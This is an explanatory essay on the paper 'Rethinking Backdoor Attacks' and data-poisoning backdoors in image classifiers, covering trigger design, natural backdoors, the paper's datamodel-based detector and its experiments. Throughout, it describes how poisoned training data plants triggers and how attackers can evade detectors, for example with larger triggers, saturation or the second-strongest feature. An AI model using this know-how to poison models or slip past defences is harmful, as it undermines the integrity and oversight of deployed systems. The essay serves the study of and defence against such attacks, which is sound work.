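# "Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" (Khaddaj et al., 2023) and the limits of backdoor detection

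## Backdoor attacks, and why a trigger can look like any other feature

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model so that a chosen pattern in the input, called the trigger, controls the output, while the model behaves normally on everything else. The attacker usually does this through the training data. An image classifier learns from a large set of pictures with labels such as "dog" or "horse", which developers often collect from the web or buy from third parties. Someone who can alter a small part of that set can train the model to respond to the trigger. The altered pictures are called poisoned examples. In 2017, Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg demonstrated the attack on a traffic-sign model, which classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a yellow sticky note on it.

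Much of the research since then has gone into detection. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj et al., 2023), from Aleksander Mądry's group at MIT and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, asks whether the problem is well defined. It argues that without some assumption about the data or the attack, a trigger is indistinguishable from an ordinary feature of the data, such as a hat or a grassy background, and that no method can therefore detect backdoors in general.

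### How the attack works

In the paper's opening example, an attacker pastes a small red square onto a small fraction of the training images and changes their labels to "dog". A model trained on the altered dataset still classifies an ordinary photograph of a horse as a horse, but it classifies the same photograph as a dog if the red square is added.

The attacker starts from a clean training set S and has an attack budget α, the largest fraction of S they may alter, which is typically about 1%. For CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, that is 500 images. On datasets gathered from the web, about 100 poisoned examples can be enough. The attacker chooses which examples to poison and designs a trigger function τ, a rule that turns an example into its poisoned version. In the red-square attack, τ adds the square and sets the label to "dog". The model then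 trains on the poisoned examples P and the untouched remainder C.

The attacker has two goals. Write Perf(A → B) for the average performance, on the examples in B, of a model trained on A. Khaddaj and colleagues measure performance by the margin, which is the score the model gives to the correct label minus the highest score it gives to any other label. If T is the set of inputs that the attacker wants to control, the goals are:

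- effectiveness: Perf(C ∪ P → τ(T)) is large;
- imperceptibility: Perf(C ∪ P → T) ≈ Perf(S → T).

Since τ changes the label along with the image, the "correct" label of a triggered input is the attacker's label, so a large value in the first line means that the attack works. The second line means that poisoning leaves performance on clean inputs roughly unchanged. The word "imperceptibility" is slightly misleading here, because a person may still be able to spot the red square in a picture. The condition is only that a developer who measures accuracy on clean test data wouldn't notice a difference.

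Attacks also differ in what they do to the labels. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) defines a dirty-label attacker as one who can add triggers and change labels, and a clean-label attacker as one who can only add triggers. The red square is a dirty-label attack, and anyone who opens one of the poisoned files may find a horse labelled "dog". A clean-label attacker avoids this by putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, hoping the model will associate the two. This is harder, because a picture of a dog already contains plenty of evidence for "dog", so the model can learn the class without the square. Alexander Turner, Dimitris Tsipras and Mądry addressed this by first distorting the images slightly, with noise computed to obscure the natural features of the class, so that the model has to rely on the trigger. An attacker who skips the distortion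 has to poison more images.

### What there is to detect

"Detecting a backdoor" can refer to different tasks. Khaddaj and colleagues aim to find the poisoned examples in a training set and remove them before training the final model. *Activation Gradient Based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* describes the core challenge of this task as finding one measure that separates clean from poisoned examples across many trigger types and poisoning rates.

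Someone who downloads a finished model has no training set to search, so they have to decide whether it has a backdoor from only the model and perhaps a few clean inputs. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, built a scanner for this situation that needs only one clean image per label. The American research programme TrojAI concentrated on the same situation because organisations so often obtain their models from outside, as Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*.

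When a model is already in use, a defender may need to decide whether a new input activates a backdoor. A method called STRIP does this by heavily altering the input. The model's prediction usually changes for an ordinary image but tends to stay the same for an image with a trigger, because the trigger outweighs whatever else is in the picture. Liu and colleagues point out that such methods assume the defender already knows the model is compromised.

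### Poisoned examples as outliers

Before 2023, the prevailing approach to detecting backdoors in datasets was to treat poisoned examples as outliers. This approach borrows from robust statistics, the study of how to draw sound conclusions from partly corrupted data. In the standard setting, a fraction 1 − ε of the data comes from a known distribution D and an adversary chooses the remaining ε. The statistician tries to find the adversary's points or to make a good estimate despite them. A poisoned training set seems to fit this description well. In 2018, Mądry himself, with Brandon Tran and Jerry Li, published Spectral Signatures, a defence that searches for outliers in a network's internal representation of the data.

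The objection concerns the assumption that the distribution of clean data is known. If clean data follow a sub-Gaussian distribution, whose extreme values are at least as rare as those of a bell curve, one can calculate how far a clean sample should spread in any direction. A direction with much more spread than that probably contains points from another source. Without this assumption, a small cluster of odd points may come from the clean distribution itself. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs. Natural image datasets contain many small, odd groups, such as the few pictures of a rare dog breed, and a good classifier needs them.

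### Hats, tennis balls, antlers and sunglasses

Khaddaj and colleagues support the objection with demonstrations on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They generated images of hats with 3DB, a software framework for debugging vision models, and pasted them onto varying numbers of cat pictures without changing the labels. Every poisoned image shows a cat in a hat and is labelled "cat", so the labels are all correct. After training, adding a hat to a picture from another class made the model more likely to predict "cat". The pasted hats look a little artificial, but the researchers note that more careful photo editing or an image generator could make them blend in.

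The group's blog post on the work, also titled *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, gives reasons both for and against calling this a backdoor attack. Somebody added a pattern to the training data that later let them steer the model. But the dataset contains only natural-looking images, and a hat is the same kind of feature as fur or whiskers, which the model is supposed to use.

A natural backdoor is a pattern that controls a model's output although nobody planted it. "Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" gives an example from ImageNet, where most pictures in the "tennis ball" class contain a small yellow ball. Superimposing a small yellow circle on pictures from other classes reliably triggered the output "tennis ball" in a model trained on data that no adversary had altered.

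For CIFAR-10, the paper cites the example of deer antlers from earlier work by Liu and colleagues. They planted a yellow rectangle as the trigger for "airplane" and tested Neural Cleanse, a detector that constructs, for each label, a pattern that makes the model assign every input to that label. For "deer", which was not the attack's target, it produced a pattern that they thought was probably an antler. For "airplane", the pattern was close to the yellow rectangle 60% of the time and looked like a wing the other 40%. A search for the planted trigger can therefore find a natural feature of the same class instead.

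Tennis balls and antlers are arguably poor examples of a vulnerability, because a picture with a tennis ball pasted onto it does show a tennis ball, and antlers are good evidence for a deer. A pattern that has little to do with what the class means is more troubling. Dao, Le and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, measured one in face recognition. From ten volunteers they picked a target person who wore black eyeglasses in most of the training photographs, and a second person who wore nothing on the face. They then tested the models on 121 photographs of the second person in sunglasses. With no sunglasses images injected into the training data, a ResNet50 network identified this person as the target in 26.21% of cases and a VGG16 network in 15.51%. These figures are attack success rates, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives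 the attacker's chosen output. Adding twelve photographs of the target in sunglasses, 5% of the target's training images, raised the rates to 75.21% and 54.7%.

Dao and colleagues suspect two causes: the target's eyeglasses resemble the sunglasses, and the sunglasses hide the eyes, which the model would otherwise use to recognise the second person. They tested the first by adding 23 photographs of the target in sunglasses and then deleting the 34 target images with the most trigger-like features. The attack's success rate on the ResNet50 fell from 61.54% to 5.98%, well below the rate with no injected images. Deleting 34 target images at random did not lower the success rate.

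The pair was handpicked, however, and is not typical. In the main experiments, which used five random pairs, the simple attack of adding sunglasses photographs to the target's images failed completely on four, even when these photographs made up 10% of the target's data. The sunglasses example shows that a natural backdoor can arise by accident in an ordinary dataset, but gives little evidence of how often this happens.

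*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang et al., 2022) suggests that natural backdoors are not rare. It examined 56 models trained on clean data in the standard way and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet model, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to be assigned to a single wrong class. Inserting the word "tomatoes" into film reviews could flip another model's classification of them as positive or negative for 90% of the test reviews. Neither pattern has any sensible connection with the answer it produces. However, Tao and colleagues found their triggers by searching each model for weaknesses, and they acknowledge that these resemble universal adversarial perturbations, which are single disturbances computed to mislead a model on most inputs. Part of the count may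 therefore reflect general fragility more than identifiable features in the data.

Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026), in *Statistical Adversaries*, started from the dataset instead. They searched ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to particular labels, used statistical controls to discard chance correlations, and showed that the remaining patterns shift predictions in a predictable way. The effect carries over between model architectures, which suggests that it comes from the data rather than any one network's quirks. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) likewise attributes natural backdoors in language models for program code to shortcuts the models learn from clean data during standard training.

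### What existing defences take for granted

If a trigger can be any feature, a working defence must rely on some further assumption, stated or not. Khaddaj and colleagues sorted the assumptions behind existing defences into four kinds.

Many defences, including Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering and SPECTRE, assume that poisoned and clean examples separate in latent space, meaning the numbers that a network's inner layers compute for each input. These defences work against a broad range of attacks, but Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker who knows about the defence can design poisoned examples that do not separate. Dao and colleagues found a similar failure with an attack whose poisoned photographs contain only faint noise and no visible trigger. Activation Clustering removed 62% of the poisoned images and SPECTRE 73%, yet the attack still succeeded 99.7% of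 the time, apparently because a small subset of the images is mostly responsible for the backdoor. A fourth filter, SCAN, removed none. Only Spectral Signatures stopped the attack, removing 97% of the poisoned images but also about a fifth of the clean ones.

Neural Cleanse depends on the trigger being small. It flags a label if the pattern it constructs for that label is much smaller than the patterns for the others, so an attacker can evade it by using a bigger trigger. In tests by Liu and colleagues on a VGG19 network and CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse detected every backdoor whose trigger covered up to 4% of the image, 40% of those covering 6%, and none of the larger ones. The hat also violates assumptions about a trigger's form, since it is neither tiny nor out of place in a photograph.

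In 2021, Charles Jin, Melinda Sun and Martin Rinard explicitly stated a different assumption, that poisoned examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones. This is plausible for dirty-label attacks, since a horse labelled "dog" teaches a model nothing useful about dogs. Another advantage is that the assumption doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like. But a suitably built clean-label attack violates it, because a model can still learn about cats from a correctly labelled picture of a cat in a hat, even when the hat is the trigger.

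Some defences instead make an assumption about the clean data. The support of a feature is the set of training examples that have it, and these defences assume that features with a support larger than the number of examples the attacker can poison are enough for good accuracy. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, for example, split the training set into separate parts, train a model on each and take a majority vote of their predictions. One poisoned example can corrupt only the model whose part contains it, so a clear majority certifies that no attack below a certain size could have changed the answer. This guarantee holds for any trigger, but the method reduces accuracy, because many useful features occur in only a few examples and a model trained on a fraction of the data may never learn them. In practice, the method can keep accuracy competitive only when it certifies robustness against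 a small number of poisoned examples.

### How far the argument reaches

Khaddaj and colleagues use examples to argue that backdoor triggers can be indistinguishable from ordinary features. They do not prove that every detector in a defined class must fail, though Pichler and colleagues later proved an impossibility result for backdoor detection. In the hat example, suppose two people end up with identical datasets. One collected photographs that happened to include many cats in hats, and the other added the hats to control the model. A detector that receives only the dataset must give the same verdict in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. To tell the cases apart, it needs outside knowledge, such as how often cats wear hats in ordinary photographs, which is an assumption about the distribution of the data.

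This reasoning covers only triggers that could have occurred naturally. An identical red square in hundreds of pictures, many of them plainly mislabelled, would not occur naturally in a photograph collection, and a person looking through the files could find it. The hat is what the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls a semantic trigger, which uses a meaningful attribute such as an accessory or clothing colour. The survey lists semantic triggers alongside patches, blended patterns and other artificial designs. The examples therefore rule out a detector that works for all triggers without assumptions, but not one that catches most of the triggers attackers actually use. The statement in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that triggers are "fundamentally indistinguishable" from natural features is too broad if read as a claim about every trigger.

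A defender may also care whether somebody planted a pattern. A planted trigger means that somebody had access to the data and intends to use the trigger, so the defender has reason to investigate the supplier and distrust everything else from the same source. A naturally occurring pattern, such as tennis balls, gives no reason to investigate anyone. Reese and colleagues write "natural vulnerabilities" instead of "natural trojans" because "trojan" implies an intent to manipulate the model.

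Khaddaj and colleagues answer that either pattern gives an attacker control of the model. If the data contain a natural feature that would work better as a trigger than the planted one, they see no reason why a defence should flag the planted one first. Tao and colleagues agree that planted and natural backdoors "can be equally exploited". This is a good answer for a defender who wants to keep outsiders from steering the model, but it is less satisfactory as a guide to cleaning a dataset. Deleting the poisoned examples of a red-square attack loses almost nothing, but deleting every image with a small yellow ball would remove most of the "tennis ball" class. Retraining may be the better remedy for natural backdoors, and Tao and colleagues report that it removed the ones they studied while lowering accuracy by less than two percentage points. Khaddaj and colleagues' answer also explains the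 assumption they substitute for the older four, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, whoever put it there.

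## Finding poisoned examples through their effect on one another

Khaddaj and colleagues build their detector on the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, so they first need a way to measure strength. They start by observing that training on some examples with the trigger helps a model classify others. A model trained on several hundred pictures that contain a red square and are labelled "dog" will give another such picture the same label, while a model that has seen none will not. A defender can look for this effect without knowing what the trigger looks like.

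### Measuring the strength of a feature

The paper defines a feature as any function φ that assigns each input a 1 or a 0, such as 1 for "contains a red square". The feature's support, Φ(S), is the set of examples in the training set S that φ assigns a 1. For the trigger, the support is the set of p poisoned examples.

Now suppose that someone trains many models, each on a random subset S′ that contains a fixed fraction β of the training set. (The paper writes α for this fraction, the same letter as for the attack budget.) The output function g(k) is the average margin on examples with the feature when the training subset contained exactly k such examples:

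g(k) = E[ f(z; S′) given that |Φ(S′)| = k and z ∉ S′ ]

Here z is a random example from the support, and f(z; S′) is the margin on z of a model trained on S′. The condition z ∉ S′ keeps the tested example out of the training data, since a model may simply memorise what it has trained on. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A few more training pictures of a rare dog breed quickly improve a model's accuracy on that breed, so the breed is a strong feature. One more picture with grass in it changes very little. To see how a trigger behaves, the researchers applied the red-square attack to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. The margin on poisoned images rose steadily with the number of other poisoned images in the training subset, while the margin on clean images stayed flat.

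### The assumption and its defence

Assumption 1 compares the trigger with every other feature φ whose support also has p examples. For some gap δ > 0,

s_trigger(βp) ≥ s_φ(βp) + δ.

A random subset contains βp poisoned examples on average. With 750 poisoned examples and subsets of half the data, βp is 375.

Khaddaj and colleagues respond to the problem of natural backdoors by saying that a defence should flag whichever feature makes the best trigger. This supports the assumption only if the strongest feature is also the best trigger. Strength is the slope of g at a single point, βp, whereas a good trigger needs a large total rise in g from no poisoned examples to all of them, so a feature can have a steeper slope than another at βp and still be the worse trigger. In slides for a seminar at Northeastern University, Hassan Mahmood also noted that an attacker could in theory escape the method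 by using the second-strongest feature. The detector would then flag the examples with the strongest feature, and the attacker's examples could stay in the dataset.

A second argument connects strength to the success of the attack. Without poisoned examples, the model should do badly on triggered inputs (otherwise it would already be compromised), so g(0) is small. If the attack works, g is large when nearly all the poisoned examples are present. By the mean value theorem, g must somewhere be at least as steep as its average slope between these two points, so s(k) must be large for some k between 0 and p.

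This is the weak step, because the assumption requires a large strength at βp and the theorem doesn't establish where g is steep. Suppose that 100 red squares are enough to teach a model the trigger completely and the attacker plants 750. Then g rises over the first 100 examples and is flat at 375, where the detector measures it. The attack works perfectly, but its measured strength is about zero, as happened in one of the paper's own experiments. Training more models on random halves wouldn't help much, since almost all of these subsets contain between 335 and 415 of the 750 poisoned examples. Measuring another part of the curve requires a different β. Even a steep slope at βp would not show that every other feature has a gentler one.

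The assumption that g(0) is small is also more accurate for some attacks than others. It holds for a dirty-label attack, because a clean model gets the mislabelled pictures wrong. In a clean-label attack on the class "dog", g measures how well the model recognises real dogs. If the attacker hasn't distorted the pictures, a clean model already recognises most of them, so g may have little room to rise even when the trigger works well on other classes.

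### Datamodels

If the defender knew the trigger, they could calculate its strength directly by counting the poisoned examples in each training subset. Since they don't, they need an estimate that covers all features at once. Khaddaj and colleagues get it from data attribution, which estimates how much each training example affects a model's output on a given input. They use datamodels, which Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Datamodels* to predict the result of training without doing the training.

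A datamodel belongs to one input z. To build it, one trains m models on random subsets S₁, …, Sₘ and records each model's margin on z. One then fits a linear formula that predicts the margin from which training examples were in the subset. If 1_S′ is a list of n ones and zeros that marks the members of S′, the prediction is w_zᵀ1_S′, the sum of the weights of all examples present. The weights minimise

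(1/m) Σᵢ (wᵀ1_Sᵢ − f(z; Sᵢ))² + λ‖w‖₁.

The first part is the squared error. The second penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero, because the output on any one picture is expected to depend on a limited number of training examples. The same pool of models works for every z, so a defender can build a datamodel for each training example without training more models. When z is a training example, the fit leaves out all subsets that contain it. The remaining data give no information about the weight of z on itself, so the penalty sets that weight to zero.

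The linear formula is surprisingly accurate, given that neural network training is highly nonlinear. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues found a correlation above 0.99 between its predictions and the true average margins on new random subsets. When they removed specific groups of 10 to 1,280 images instead of random ones, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.96. The largest weights usually belong to images that look like z, with positive weights for images of the same class and negative weights for images from other classes.

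They took 300 random CIFAR-10 test images and searched for small sets of training images whose removal makes models misclassify each one. Removing 250 or fewer training images was enough for about half of the test images, and removing fewer than 40 was enough for a fifth. Predictions on ordinary images can therefore also depend heavily on small groups of training examples, so this dependence may not make a planted trigger stand out.

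In a simulation with features that occurred in 10% to 50% of the examples, small subsets better revealed the effects of common features, and large subsets better revealed those of rare ones. Similarly, for one CIFAR-10 image, datamodels built from 10% subsets identified a set of near-duplicates that datamodels built from 50% subsets missed. The sampling fraction β therefore affects which group sizes show up best, and a defender usually has to choose it without knowing how many examples the attacker has poisoned.

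Khaddaj and colleagues mention in their blog post that other attribution methods, such as TRAK, could be used instead of datamodels to compute the weights.

### From weights to strength

Lemma 1 turns datamodel weights into an estimate of feature strength. Let v be the list of ones and zeros that marks the support of a feature, and let p be the number of ones. Define

h(v) = v/p − (1 − v)/(n − p).

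Multiplying the weights w_z by h(v) gives the average weight of the examples with the feature minus the average weight of the examples without it. According to the lemma, the mean of this difference over all z in the support approximates the strength:

| s(βp) − (1/p) Σ w_zᵀh(v) | ≤ C √ε n^(1/4)

The sum runs over the support, C is a constant, and ε bounds the mean squared error of the datamodels. The paper's second assumption is that such a bound holds.

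The formula follows from the fixed size of the subsets. If a subset contains one more example with the feature, it must contain one fewer without it. The probability of being in the subset therefore rises by 1/p for each example with the feature and falls by 1/(n − p) for each of the others. Because the datamodel is linear, the expected change in its prediction is the sum of its weights, each multiplied by the corresponding change in probability, which is w_zᵀh(v).

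The factor n^(1/4) arises because datamodels are accurate on average over all random subsets, but the lemma requires them to be accurate on subsets with exactly βp examples of the feature. In the worst case, such subsets make up only about one in √n of the total, and all the error might fall on them. Their squared error could then be about √n times the average, and taking the square root gives n^(1/4), which is about 15 for CIFAR-10.

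### Poisoned examples as a block of large weights

Put the datamodels of all n training examples side by side as the columns of a table W, so that the entry in row i and column j is the effect of training example i on the model's margin for example j. By Lemma 1, the set of p examples with the greatest estimated strength is the one that maximises h(v)ᵀWv. Apart from a constant factor, this is the same as maximising

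vᵀWv − (p/n)·1ᵀWv.

The first term adds up the entries whose row and column both belong to the chosen set, which are the effects of the chosen examples on one another. The second subtracts the effect that p randomly chosen rows would have on the same columns. Since poisoned examples raise one another's margins, they should form a block with an unusually large sum. The paper calls this a maximum-sum submatrix, although its rows and columns need not be adjacent in the table.

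In a small illustration, the training set has six examples, of which 1 and 2 are poisoned, 3 and 4 show dogs of the same rare breed, and 5 and 6 are ordinary. The weights are 3.0 between 1 and 2 in both directions, 0.5 between 3 and 4, and 0.1 between all other pairs, with zeros on the diagonal. With n = 6 and p = 2, the second term is a third of the sum of the two chosen columns.

| Chosen set | Effects on one another | One third of the column sums | Objective |
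|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 6.0 | 2.27 | 3.73 |
| {3, 4} | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| {1, 3} | 0.2 | 1.43 | −1.23 |

The poisoned pair has the highest score by a wide margin. The rare dogs also score above zero, because they help each other more than the other examples help them. The mixed pair scores poorly because example 1 depends strongly on example 2, which is outside the set. In terms of Lemma 1, the estimated strength is 1.4 for the poisoned pair and 0.15 for the dogs.

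### Searching by swaps

With six examples there are only 15 pairs to check, but with 50,000 examples the number of possible sets of 750 has about 1,690 digits. Khaddaj and colleagues describe the problem as NP-hard, which means no known method solves all large cases quickly. They cite *Mining a Sub-Matrix of Maximal Sum* (Branders, Schaus and Dupont, 2017), which studied tables of gene activity in different patients. Branders and colleagues solve a slightly different problem, because they choose rows and columns separately and set no size in advance. Once the columns are chosen, the best rows are those with a positive sum across those columns.

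The detector has to use the same examples for rows and columns, and the problem is still NP-hard with this restriction. Suppose each entry of W is 1 if two people in a group know each other and 0 if they don't, and everyone has the same number of acquaintances. The second term is then the same for every set of p people, so the best possible set is one in which all p know each other. Finding such a set is a classic NP-hard problem. Khaddaj and colleagues found that Gurobi, a commercial solver, needed several days for a single instance.

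They therefore use a local search, adapted from Brian Kernighan and Shen Lin's 1970 method for dividing networks into parts. It starts with a random set of the required size and repeatedly swaps one example in the set for one outside it, choosing the swap that raises the objective most, until no swap raises it. Since the defender doesn't know p, they run the search for ten set sizes, doubling from 10 to 5,120, with 1,000 random starts for each.

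The search can stop at the wrong set, even in the small example. From {1, 3} it goes straight to {1, 2}. From {3, 4} it goes nowhere, because every single swap lowers the objective. Over all 15 possible starting pairs, nine lead to {1, 2}, five to {3, 4} and one to {5, 6}. For this reason the detector does not rely on any one result and gives each example i a score based on how often it appears in the final sets:

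sᵢ = Σ_k (1/k) × (number of final sets of size k that contain i)

If the search in the small example ran once from each pair, the poisoned examples would score 4.5, the rare dogs 2.5 and the ordinary pictures 0.5. The defender then removes the examples with the highest scores.

Dividing by k gives each final set one point in total, shared equally among its members, so small groups can score very highly. Ten near-identical pictures that fill every final set of size 10 would receive 100 points each, while a poisoned example that appears in every set of size 640 receives about 1.6 points from that size. A few tight natural groups may rank above the poisoned examples, though they would be a small share of the removed data if the defender removes thousands of examples. The scores also only rank the examples. A clean dataset has a highest-scoring group too, and the method does not indicate whether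 an attack took place.

### What the guarantee covers

Lemma 2 is the basis for the paper's statement that the method provably finds the poisoned examples. If Assumption 1 holds with a gap

δ > 2pC √ε n^(1/4),

then the set of poisoned examples is the only set of size p that maximises the objective. The lemma applies to an exact search with the correct p. The detector uses an approximate search and ten guesses for p, so the guarantee does not carry over to it, even when the condition holds.

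The condition is hard to check. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that a suitable C exists but never give its value. Following their proof for random halves of CIFAR-10 and 750 poisoned examples gives a value near 1, so C is probably not the main difficulty.

The paper also uses two definitions of the gap. The main text defines strength as an average over the examples in the support, so δ is a difference between two averages. The proof in the appendix uses a difference between two sums over p examples, which is p times as large. Converting the sums to averages removes the factor p, and the condition becomes δ > 2C √ε n^(1/4). The lemma in the main text is therefore still correct, but it requires a gap p times larger than necessary.

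A more serious problem is that the definition of a feature includes any yes-or-no function of the input. Practically every set of p training examples is therefore the support of some feature, and the search covers every such set. Swapping one poisoned example for an ordinary picture gives a new "feature" with support of the same size, and Assumption 1 requires the trigger to be stronger than that feature by δ as well.

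The paper does not calculate how large δ can then be, but a simple case gives a good estimate. Suppose each poisoned example has the same weight on every other poisoned example and all remaining weights are zero. After the swap, each remaining poisoned example has lost one of the p − 1 examples that contributed to its strength, and the ordinary picture contributes nothing. Together these changes lower the average strength by a fraction of about 2/p. For p = 750, δ can therefore be at most about 0.3% of the trigger's own strength.

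In a plot by Khaddaj and colleagues, strengths reach roughly 0.01 units of margin per additional example, which would make δ about 0.00003. Even under the corrected condition, with C near 1, the typical error of the datamodels would have to be below about a millionth of a unit of margin. The correlation of just over 0.99 that Ilyas and colleagues reported is excellent for most purposes but falls far short of this accuracy. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the search may still find the poisoned examples when the condition fails, but only experiments can show whether it does.

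Khaddaj and colleagues write in a footnote that φ should ideally be limited to a class of "valid" features, and that their results would still hold with minor adaptations. If only recognisable properties such as squares, hats and dog breeds counted, the near-copies would drop out and δ could be much larger. But the search would then have to skip every set that doesn't correspond to a valid feature, and the algorithm can't do this. Someone would also have to specify which features are valid, which requires the kind of knowledge about natural images that the first half of the paper argues nobody has.

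A guarantee of finding more than 90% of the poisoned examples might be more useful than a guarantee of finding all of them. A defender loses almost nothing if the best set contains 749 of the 750 poisoned examples and one ordinary picture. In the simple case above, a set that contains a fraction q of the poisoned examples has about q² of the trigger's strength, so any set that misses at least a tenth of them is at least 19% weaker. The 90% guarantee could therefore use a gap about seventy times larger than the one available when every poisoned example must be found.

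## What the experiments showed and where attribution fails

The guarantee does not cover the approximate search that Khaddaj and colleagues run, so the evidence for their detector comes from experiments. They tested it against eight attacks on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-9, a small image classifier that trains in about 40 seconds.

### The eight attacks

Experiments 1 to 4 are dirty-label attacks, which combine two triggers with two poisoning rates, 1.5% and 5%. Experiments 5 and 6 are clean-label attacks at the same two rates, in which the attacker distorts the pictures before adding the trigger. Experiments 7 and 8 leave out the distortion and make up for it with more poisoned pictures, 5% and 10%. (Ten per cent of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, as many as a whole class contains. If the rate refers to the full training set, every picture of the target class in experiment 8 carries the trigger.)

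The experiments use two kinds of small triggers. The first is a fixed pattern in the top left corner, such as a single black pixel or a black square three pixels wide. The second consists of three patterns, each with its own position. Every poisoned training image gets one of the three at random, and the attacker adds all three at test time to strengthen the effect.

For each experiment, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random subsets of the data, usually half of it. This took about a day on 16 V100 chips, with three models sharing each chip. Training on half the data takes about half the time, so the work equals roughly 50,000 training runs on the full dataset. If each full run took a day on one chip, the same procedure would occupy 16 chips for more than eight years.

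The researchers then scored the training images, removed the top 10% (20% in experiment 2) and trained a new model on the rest.

### Results

The most informative comparison is with Inverse Self-Paced Learning (ISPL), a defence by Jin, Sun and Rinard that assumes that training on poisoned examples does not improve accuracy on clean ones. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Experiment | Attack | Poisoned | No defence | ISPL | Khaddaj and colleagues |
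|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dirty-label | 1.5% | 87.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | Dirty-label | 5% | 96.4 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | Dirty-label | 1.5% | 50.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | Dirty-label | 5% | 99.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| 5 | Clean-label, distorted | 1.5% | 15.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 6 | Clean-label, distorted | 5% | 58.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 7 | Clean-label, undistorted | 5% | 26.1 | 9.9 | 3.6 |
| 8 | Clean-label, undistorted | 10% | 50.6 | 26.1 | 3.4 |

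The attribution method reduces the success rate of every attack to between 0.8% and 3.6%. The paper's appendix lists the defense as successful against only seven of the eight attacks, but the rates it gives are low for all eight. The rates could hardly be much lower, because a clean classifier also puts some pictures into the target class by mistake. With 86% accuracy and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, this would happen about 1.5% of the time.

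ISPL, the attribution method's best rival, does slightly better than it in the first six experiments but fails in the last two, where the poisoned pictures violate ISPL's assumption because they are correctly labelled and undistorted. The distortion in experiments 5 and 6 presumably makes the pictures much less useful for classifying clean ones. The attribution method therefore beats ISPL on only two attacks, neither of which was very strong to begin with.

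The filters that look for outliers in latent space mostly did worse. Activation Clustering barely weakened any of the four dirty-label attacks. Spectral Signatures stopped the attacks in experiments 5 and 6, but those in experiments 1, 2 and 4 still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

Several of the attacks were too weak to be a demanding test. Without a defence, only experiments 1, 2 and 4 had attack success rates above 60%, and experiment 5 reached 15.7%.

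The method also reduces accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, compared with less than 1 for ISPL, partly because it removes so many images. When 750 images are poisoned and the defender deletes 5,000, at least 4,250 of the deleted images are clean. Deleting fewer images would keep many of the clean ones, but the defender doesn't know how many are poisoned.

Khaddaj and colleagues also measured how well the method ranks the images. In one test, they estimated the trigger's strength on every training image and used the true list of poisoned examples to check whether it was higher on the poisoned ones. Outside experiment 2, the AUROC was between 97.0% and 99.9%, which they read as support for the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature. But the test only compares the trigger's strength on poisoned and clean images, so the AUROC would be just as high even if another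 feature were stronger.

The detector's own scores, computed without the list, had an AUROC between 74.4% and 95.5%. The largest gap was in experiment 3, where the AUROC fell from 98.0% with the list to 74.4% without it, so the search and scoring lose much of the information in the datamodels. The defence still worked in that experiment because it needs only enough of the poisoned images to land in the top 10%, whereas the AUROC depends on the ranking of all of them.

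### When the backdoor is saturated

In Experiment 2, 5% of the data was poisoned, so a random half of the training set contained about 1,250 poisoned images, more than the model needed to learn the trigger completely. The measured strength was therefore close to zero at first, and the AUROC was 60.9% even with the true list. When the researchers trained new models on random 30% subsets, which contained about 750 poisoned images, the strength increased and the AUROC rose to 99.3%.

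The poisoning rate alone does not predict this failure. Experiment 4 had the same rate and the same number of poisoned images per subset but used a different trigger, and its AUROC on random halves was 97.7%. A backdoor saturates sooner when the model learns its trigger more easily, and attackers have a strong incentive to choose an easily learned trigger.

Khaddaj and colleagues diagnosed the problem by plotting the model's output against the number of poisoned images in the subset. They also removed 20% of the data instead of 10% because they knew that this attack had more poisoned images. A defender would not know which images are poisoned or how many there are. The defender could repeat the procedure with several subset sizes, training another 100,000 models each time, and compare the estimated strength of the best sets found at each size. This might work without knowledge of the attack,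 but natural features also change in strength with subset size, and nobody has shown that the comparison would identify the right size.

### What the experiments left out

All the triggers in the experiments are artificial patterns. The researchers did not run the detector on the cats in hats, which would have been the natural test of their argument. They also did not report what it removes from an unpoisoned dataset.

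None of the attackers in the experiments knew about the defence. An informed attacker could aim for saturation, or use the second-strongest feature, as Mahmood suggested. All the results come from one small network and one dataset of 50,000 tiny images. The computation needed for the datamodels alone makes larger tests difficult.

### Cheaper estimates of influence

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), which comes partly from the same group, is the most accurate replacement so far. It calculates how a model's output would respond to a small change in the weight of each training example by differentiating backwards through the entire training run. In tests that removed random 1% portions of CIFAR-10 and retrained a ResNet-9, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods.

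For a single output, MAGIC takes only three to five times as much compute as training the model. But the backdoor detector needs the effects on all 50,000 training images, and each image is a separate output. Running MAGIC for all of them would take as much compute as 150,000 to 250,000 training runs, at least three times what the datamodels took. MAGIC also requires a "smooth" training procedure, in which small changes to the data have regular effects, and many standard procedures need modification to meet this requirement.

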